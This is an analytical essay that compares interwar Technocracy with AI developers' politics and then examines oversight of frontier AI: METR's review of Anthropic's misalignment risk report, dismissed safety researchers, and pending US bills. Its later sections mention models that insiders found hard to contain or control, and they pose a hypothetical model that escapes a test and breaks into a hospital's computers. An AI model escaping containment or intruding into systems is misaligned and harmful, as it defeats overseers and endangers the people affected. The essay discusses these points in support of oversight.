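Joshua Haldeman was a Saskatchewan chiropractor who lost his farm in the Depression. According to *Doctor Strange* (Lorinc, 2025), he chaired a local association of the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation, a left-wing party, in 1934. He joined Technocracy Inc. in 1936 and became its research director for the province. After Canada banned the organisation in 1940, he defended it in a newspaper advertisement and was convicted. He quit when its American leaders declared support for the Soviet Union, then joined Social Credit, a right-wing populist party. He moved to South Africa in 1950 and died in a plane crash in January 1974, when Musk was two.

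Lepore finds many similarities between Haldeman and his grandson, Elon Musk. Technocrats used numbers for names (Haldeman was 10450-1), and Musk has a son called X Æ A-12. Haldeman wanted a watchdog agency to fight government waste, and in 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal jobs. But Haldeman seems to have proposed the watchdog in South Africa, long after he had left Technocracy, and many politicians with no family connection to Technocracy have also promised to cut waste.

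Haldeman's politics are weak evidence of Musk's. Musk could as easily have inherited the left-wing views Haldeman held in 1934, or the views of his three other grandparents. It is reasonable to infer from the family connection that Musk is "likely to be aware" of the movement (University of Portsmouth, 2025), but he could be aware of it without supporting it. Some of the supposed evidence is also wrong. Duke (2025), in *Photo Does NOT Show Elon Musk's Grandfather Joshua Haldeman At Technocracy Office*, found that a photograph circulating online as a picture of Haldeman actually showed Scott.

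Musk's own words would be better evidence. *Elon Musk on Twitter* (Bomey, 2019) reports that in June 2019 he tweeted that he was speeding up work on his Starship rocket "to build the Martian Technocracy". He evidently knew the word, though perhaps he used it as a joke. But three years earlier he had said that a Martian colony would probably be a direct democracy, in which people vote on issues themselves. *Muskian Futurism* (Ranger and Ranger, 2025) traces his outlook to contemporary futurism, cyber-libertarianism, neo-reaction, white supremacism and personal self-interest, but does not list the Technocracy movement.

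DOGE is a better example of the resemblance, since Musk and a group of young technologists gained influence over agencies without winning an election. But an elected president gave Musk that influence, and judges blocked some of its cuts. Scott wanted to bring the whole economy under one hierarchy, whereas Musk wanted a smaller government and left private owners alone.

### Four arguments, then and now

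M. King Hubbert, who wrote the Technocrats' textbook, thought the Technate was inevitable and that people's preferences therefore didn't matter. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that the AI revolution was "unstoppable". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the technology's progress "inexorable" in April 2025, but insisted that people could steer it. Both statements resemble Hubbert's claim of inevitability, but neither man concluded that preferences were irrelevant, and Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown makes sense only if people can slow AI down. Andreessen rejected inevitability, quoting the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined".

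Anthropic relies on a milder version of inevitability when it argues that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. This is a serious argument because a company that abstains might only help a more careless competitor. But every developer can reason this way, and AI then arrives sooner partly because they all do. Anthropic is also asking the public to trust a developer's character, as William Henry Smyth asked it to trust his council of scientists. Unlike Smyth, Anthropic has supported some outside checks.

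The interwar technocrats' argument from superior knowledge is harder to match among AI developers. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* portrays tech leaders as people who believe they alone understand what needs to be done, such as Musk with the settlement of space. That is a critic's view of their motives, and some developers have said nearly the opposite. When an interviewer on CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He added that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation. Hubbert would not have objected to unelected leaders, since he thought people who understood a job should choose who did it.

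Peter Thiel, an early backer of both OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He worried that voters would restrict capitalism, but did not claim that engineers were better qualified to govern.

The closest match is the offer of abundance in place of consent. The Technocrats promised so much wealth that people would not miss their votes. Andreessen concedes that machines remove choices from people's lives, but says the loss is "more than offset" by the freedom that comes with material abundance. That may be true for many people, but he makes the trade on everyone's behalf, and a person who would rather keep the choices cannot easily opt out of a society that has given them up.

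Altman's 2021 essay also promised abundance. He proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies and private land, and estimated that within a decade it could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year. The Technocrats had advertised $20,000 for every family in 1933, when a dollar bought far more. Unlike theirs, his plan would have depended on consent, because Congress would have had to pass the tax.

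Musk came closer to the Technocrats' economics in a November 2025 podcast interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. He predicted that money would eventually disappear and called energy the true currency, an idea that closely resembles the energy certificate. But he was making a forecast and didn't propose a system of accounts like Hubbert's.

Developers also appeal to emergency, but not all for the same purpose. Technocrats predicted the collapse of the price system, and Japan's wartime government used the need for production to override its own laws. OpenAI similarly cited competition with China when it asked for relief from state AI laws in 2025. But in 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who take that risk seriously have usually wanted more outside control of developers,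 whereas interwar technocrats used emergencies to argue for giving technicians more power.

### Owners rather than engineers

The members of the Technical Alliance, Scott's first group, agreed only that capitalism was inefficient and was holding industry back, according to The Brooklyn Rail. Technocracy Inc. later proposed abolishing prices and private ownership of industry. AI developers, however, depend on investors, who expect a return. Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices, which would not exist in the Technate. Veblen's plan also had no place for venture capitalists like him, because they own parts of companies where they do not work.

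The line between owner and engineer is less clear than it was in 1919, since many founders have written software themselves and many engineers own shares. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman was back within five days. This was about as close as the industry has come to the engineers' strike Veblen described, and it showed that he was right about technicians' power. But he had expected engineers to be less self-interested, and OpenAI's employees used their power to restore a chief executive whom the investors also wanted back, when many employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

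Several critics therefore focus on wealth rather than expertise. On the left, the Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* traces Silicon Valley's right-wing politics partly to the writer George Gilder, also on Andreessen's list, who thought inventors and investors better suited to lead than politicians or academics. The institute also cites Andreessen's and Thiel's admiration for Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with rule by something like a chief executive. Yarvin's proposal leaves as little room for elections as the Technate, but it models government on a company and does not require the ruler to be an engineer.

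On the right, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, has accused tech billionaires of "techno-feudalism". A feudal lord rules because he owns land, whether or not he has any expertise, so the term fits investor-funded companies better than "technocracy" does.

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation has a more ordinary explanation for why tech investors turned against the Democrats: "venture capitalists are still capitalists". It notes that Ben Horowitz was shocked by a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, the increase in value of assets not yet sold. American Affairs, a policy journal that grew out of the pro-Trump right, objects that neither love of money nor an engineer's narrow obsession with technology adequately explains the industry. Both may still explain a good deal about particular people. For example, someone who stands to lose a fortune to a tax has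 reason to oppose it whether or not he shares Marinetti's ideas.

AI investors also differ from the Technocrats in their approach to elections. Scott's movement shunned them. Leading the Future, the investors' political network, copied the cryptocurrency industry's methods to elect friendly members of Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Such spending can weaken democratic oversight, but investors who spend millions on congressional races still expect Congress to make the laws.

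### Calling the regulators technocrats

Some opponents of AI regulation say that its supporters are the real technocrats. Andreessen comes close to saying this when he attacks credentialed experts for "playing God with everyone else's lives" without bearing the consequences. This use of "technocrats" comes from the writer Virginia Postrel, another of his patron saints. Her 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* applies the word to people who want to manage change centrally according to a plan. By that definition, a government office that approves AI models before release is technocratic and a company that releases them is not.

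The charge is partly fair even on the usual definition of technocracy. Most of a licensing agency's staff would be appointed experts. They might block a useful model out of excessive caution, and the patients it could have helped would have no vote.

But legislators would decide what the agency could do and could later abolish it, and a developer could challenge its decisions in court. The experts inside a company are unelected too, and someone who has bought neither its shares nor its products has even less influence over them. The charge of technocracy makes little sense against a law that only requires developers to publish safety plans, because such a law gives experts no power to decide anything.

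### What technology founders think

The best survey of technology founders shows that they disliked regulation but did not want a weak state. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra invited 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, to take a survey in February 2017. Of these, 691 (16 per cent) replied, and the paper analyses the 603 who were US citizens or residents. The researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public, and asked each group which of four combinations of positions came closest to their views.

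| Should the government tightly regulate business? | Should it tax the wealthy for social programmes? | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| No | Yes | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Yes | No | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| No | No | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

About 79 per cent of founders opposed tight regulation, compared with about 36 per cent of Democratic donors. Yet 82 per cent of the founders supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 75 per cent had backed Hillary Clinton for president. Only 23.5 per cent agreed that government should do nothing except provide defence and police, compared with 44 per cent of Democrats in the public sample.

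Broockman and colleagues tested whether founders were just protecting their own industry. They randomly asked some people whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's practice was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public sample thought the florists were unfair. Few founders sell flowers, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. Computer science students at Stanford already held many of the founders' views, while biology students there did not, which suggests that the industry attracts people who think this way.

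The florist result also counts against the comparison with Technocracy. Almost all the founders were comfortable with prices that rise and fall with demand, which the Technocrats wanted to abolish.

The survey provides little evidence about frontier AI. The researchers asked about drones, self-driving cars and internet data when few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI. Most of the founders ran much smaller companies than today's leading developers. The founders also did not say whether outsiders should be able to inspect a dangerous product or stop its release, and someone who thinks high prices for roses are fair might well want outsiders to have both powers.

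Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since, and the industry's politics have changed. Fortune (2025) described chief executives, investors and founders moving towards conservative or libertarian views while many tech workers remained liberal or progressive. In 2023, Malhotra still described the founders as economically liberal but hostile to regulation, in a piece discussed in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023). He expected the founders, who fitted neither party, to seek influence from outside both, much as the AI industry's political groups later did.

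The wider public supports regulating AI much more than the founders did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate it, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53 per cent said too little. The founders answered different questions several years earlier, so the two surveys cannot measure the gap precisely, but it is probably large.

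### Where the comparison holds

The evidence that AI developers' ideas descend from interwar ideologies consists of a borrowed sentence and a relative whom Musk can hardly have known. The evidence of resemblance is stronger, especially when investors offer abundance as compensation for lost choices or treat a race as a reason to loosen outside control. But the developers mostly don't conclude, as the Technocrats did, that technical competence entitles people to govern and that elections should end.

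It is harder to judge whether AI developers' ideas would have the same consequences as those of the interwar technocrats, because Technocracy Inc. never governed anything. The interwar engineers who did hold office mostly served dictatorships that could arrest them, and no AI developer is in that position. Critics who predict that AI companies will produce a Technate, the engineer-run society that Technocracy Inc. proposed, are therefore comparing them with a plan that nobody carried out.

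The comparison is strongest on the difficulty of checking what experts say. Soviet leaders often could not check what their engineers told them, and a legislator who wants to know whether a new AI model is dangerous may also have to rely largely on tests that its developer designed, ran and chose to publish. This difficulty does not depend on ideology, because the legislator would have trouble checking the results even if the developer sincerely believed in democracy.

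## What the interwar record implies for overseeing AI developers

Legislators need their own engineers and honest reports from engineers inside AI companies to check what the developers tell them. They also need a way to stop a dangerous project when the company wants to continue, but the Soviet case shows the risk of giving that power to the wrong part of the state.

### Engineers who work for the overseers

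Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people at six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators kept accepting: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies had to lead it to protect American values.

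Senators sometimes left out the industry's own caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

Other examples are less convincing. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker did not get the image from him. Leach also did not compare senators' views before and after the testimony. The study describes ten of 16 participants as industry representatives but counts 21 witnesses, so the industry share is uncertain.

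Although Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development, he did not simply adopt the industry's view. In 2025, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI. According to the bill's text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), one purpose of the programme is to provide Congress with "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for oversight.

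Congress used to have more technical help. Its Office of Technology Assessment wrote reports for members from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California called himself "far from an expert" after four years of studying AI, and doubted that all his colleagues had made the same effort.

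A review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, shows what outside specialists can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting on aims their developers did not intend, which is known as misalignment. METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

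A legislator who read only Anthropic's conclusion would have learned that the risk was low. METR's reasons are more useful, because a risk that is low only because the models lack ability will probably rise as they improve. But METR is a private group and cannot order Anthropic to change anything.

Hiring experts will not help much if nobody knows how to do the tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. METR was similarly not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

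This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety. It also leaves legislators with a decision that engineers cannot make for them. If the tests are inconclusive, the law can let the developer go ahead until someone shows the model is dangerous, or make the developer wait until someone shows it is safe. Either rule will sometimes be wrong, and people who fully understand the tests can still disagree about which mistake is worse.

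### Engineers who disagree with their employers

Overseers also depend on what engineers inside the companies are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

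OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was Korbak's job. All three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

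Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the rules and the messages, and OpenAI is a party to the dispute. A court or labour regulator that could read the rules and the messages would be much better placed to decide.

The researchers were in far less danger than Palchinsky, whom the Soviet state executed in secret, and they could argue their case in public. But a dismissal can still frighten colleagues into silence.

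California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators, so an employee who reported the same danger to an evaluator such as METR might have no protection under that law. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, June 2026), a draft federal bill, included a section to protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation.

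Companies have fair reasons to object to protecting every employee disclosure. A document that explains how a model escaped its safeguards could help a criminal do the same, and a rival might learn from it how to build the model. The employee may also be mistaken. A law can address most of these problems by protecting reports to a few official bodies that can keep secrets and have the staff to investigate. Employees could then have their concerns heard without being able to block the company's decisions.

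More employees may have something to report. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had internally tested models far more powerful than their public ones and found them hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. "Many" could mean fifty people or several thousand, so the report is better evidence that the fear exists than of how common it is.

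AI company employees seem more willing to sign a statement when their employers agree with it. More than 100 signed the 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, which several of their companies opposed. In July 2026, more than 1,300, including chief executives and co-founders, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Fear of employers could explain part of the difference, but the companies had also grown, and people may have become more worried.

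### A veto outside the company

Axios also found employees debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If that is right, a law that applies only when a company releases a model could miss some of the most dangerous ones.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

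| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block |
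| Stage in early December | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |

All three bills would give someone outside the company a veto, which neither Veblen's council nor the Technate allowed. They would also avoid Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, because even a developer that understands its model better than anyone else could not decide alone to expose the public to it.

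The details determine which models the veto covers. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later substantial modifications. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the definition, however dangerous it was. The SAFE AI Act most directly addresses the problem Anthropic described, because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release.

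None of these bills is law, and political support for them is thin. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the original bill, which went to committee on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, shows that its supporters wanted uniform national rules. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined her revision. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

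Congress is slow even when members of both parties want to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for another 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A developer that released a new model every three months would release six in that time.

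The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, which helps. But someone has to notice the emergency first, and the bill's other measures would make that likely. Congress could start with the evaluators and leave the more complicated standards until later.

Developers may also influence the law meant to restrain them. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The draft shows what Anthropic wanted, but the sponsors of the December bills proposed stronger controls.

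A company's support for a rule does not prove that the rule is weak. OpenAI endorsed compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The usefulness of those audits will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor hired by a developer has a reason to please it, just as credit rating agencies had a reason to please the banks that paid them to rate the risky securities those banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers.

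### When the state holds the power

Some campaigners want the government to set the rules instead of only checking the rules companies write for themselves. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (2026) asked for mandatory standards and independent audits, arguing that companies should not write the rules for their own products. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs making the same argument: "No industry gets to police itself".

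The Soviet government did not let its engineers police themselves, but the power it took from them went to the party rather than the public. A law that moves decisions from AI companies to the government increases democratic oversight only if the public can control the government.

American officials face elections, courts and a free press, which Soviet officials did not. Still, letting the Commerce Secretary block any frontier model would give a lot of power to someone the president can dismiss. A president could use it to punish a company whose chatbot criticised the government, or to protect a company whose owner had funded the president's campaign. Congress could make both abuses harder by requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for each decision and letting a court review them quickly. It could also give some members and staff access to the evaluators' secret findings.

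Nationalising AI companies would concentrate power even further. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by an institute that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, notes approvingly that the 2025 bill keeps even nationalisation "on the table". Nationalisation might end the race between American companies, but it would make the government responsible for both building the models and judging their safety.

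The United States tried something similar with nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress broke it up and gave regulation to a separate commission. The three AI bills would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, so the regulator could face the same conflict.

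Governments also buy AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that governments use the companies' products for security and surveillance and are reluctant to disclose how those products work. A regulator might therefore hesitate to stop a model that the army is already using.

Veitch goes further, arguing that neither democratic nor authoritarian states can hold autonomous AI to account. The law judges people and companies, which can form intentions and respond to punishment, but an AI agent is not a legal person and fines do not deter it. The SAFE AI Act partly addresses this by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. This works as long as someone can identify the developer and the developer can pay. Liability would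 do little about a model that kept running on computers nobody could trace.

The regulator's experts could become hard to control too. They would know more than the politicians overseeing them, and much of their evidence would be secret. If they wrongly held back a useful medical model for a year, the patients it could have helped might never find out. It would help to publish most decisions, even after a delay, and to let developers bring in their own experts to dispute the findings.

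Many people might not mind leaving such decisions to experts. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries whether government by experts rather than elected officials was a good way to govern. A median of 49 per cent said it was, and a median of 78 per cent said the same of representative democracy, so many people evidently liked both.

In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 per cent of Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. They may have answered this way because they are tired of politicians, and the question did not ask them to weigh an algorithm against a power they would lose. In a 2020 experiment with 572 people, Starke and Lünich compared reactions to European Union decisions made by politicians, by AI alone, or by politicians with AI's help. Participants rated the process and results about as legitimate when politicians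 used AI as when they decided without it, but considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate.

A person can welcome expert advice and still object to experts who answer to nobody. Even if most people wanted an unelected body to decide everything about AI, they might change their minds after a few years, and they could act on that only if they had kept the power to abolish the body.

### The SAFE AI Act in practice

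Suppose Congress passes the SAFE AI Act and its main provisions take effect in 2029. A developer finishes training a new model, which escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer fixes the fault and wants to use the model internally to design its successor, with hardly any human supervision.

Government evaluators inside the company could inspect the model before this internal use began, so they would not have to rely on the developer's summary the way the Soviet chairman relied on Khabarov's account of his own telephone system. But the public would see only what the government or the developer chose or were required to publish, so the bill's disclosure rules would matter a great deal.

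The Commerce Secretary could block the model's release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the developer used the model internally, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, could require meaningful human oversight and make the developer limit how fast its models' abilities grew. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let the office ban fully automated AI research.

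Under the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe, the government could not dismiss the developer's chief executive, and the company's directors would keep that power. This may be acceptable, because the chief executive would be running a company rather than a country, and the government could stop the company's most dangerous projects. But an executive who repeatedly hid test results might treat civil penalties as a business expense. American bank regulators can remove a bank's officers for unsafe practices, and Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power, with an appeal to the courts.

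The hospital could sue the developer for the break-in, unlike the woman who lost her ferry in the Technate, who had nobody to sue. Its patients could also vote against a president whose Commerce Secretary had ignored the evaluators' warnings, but only if someone had told them about the warnings before the election.
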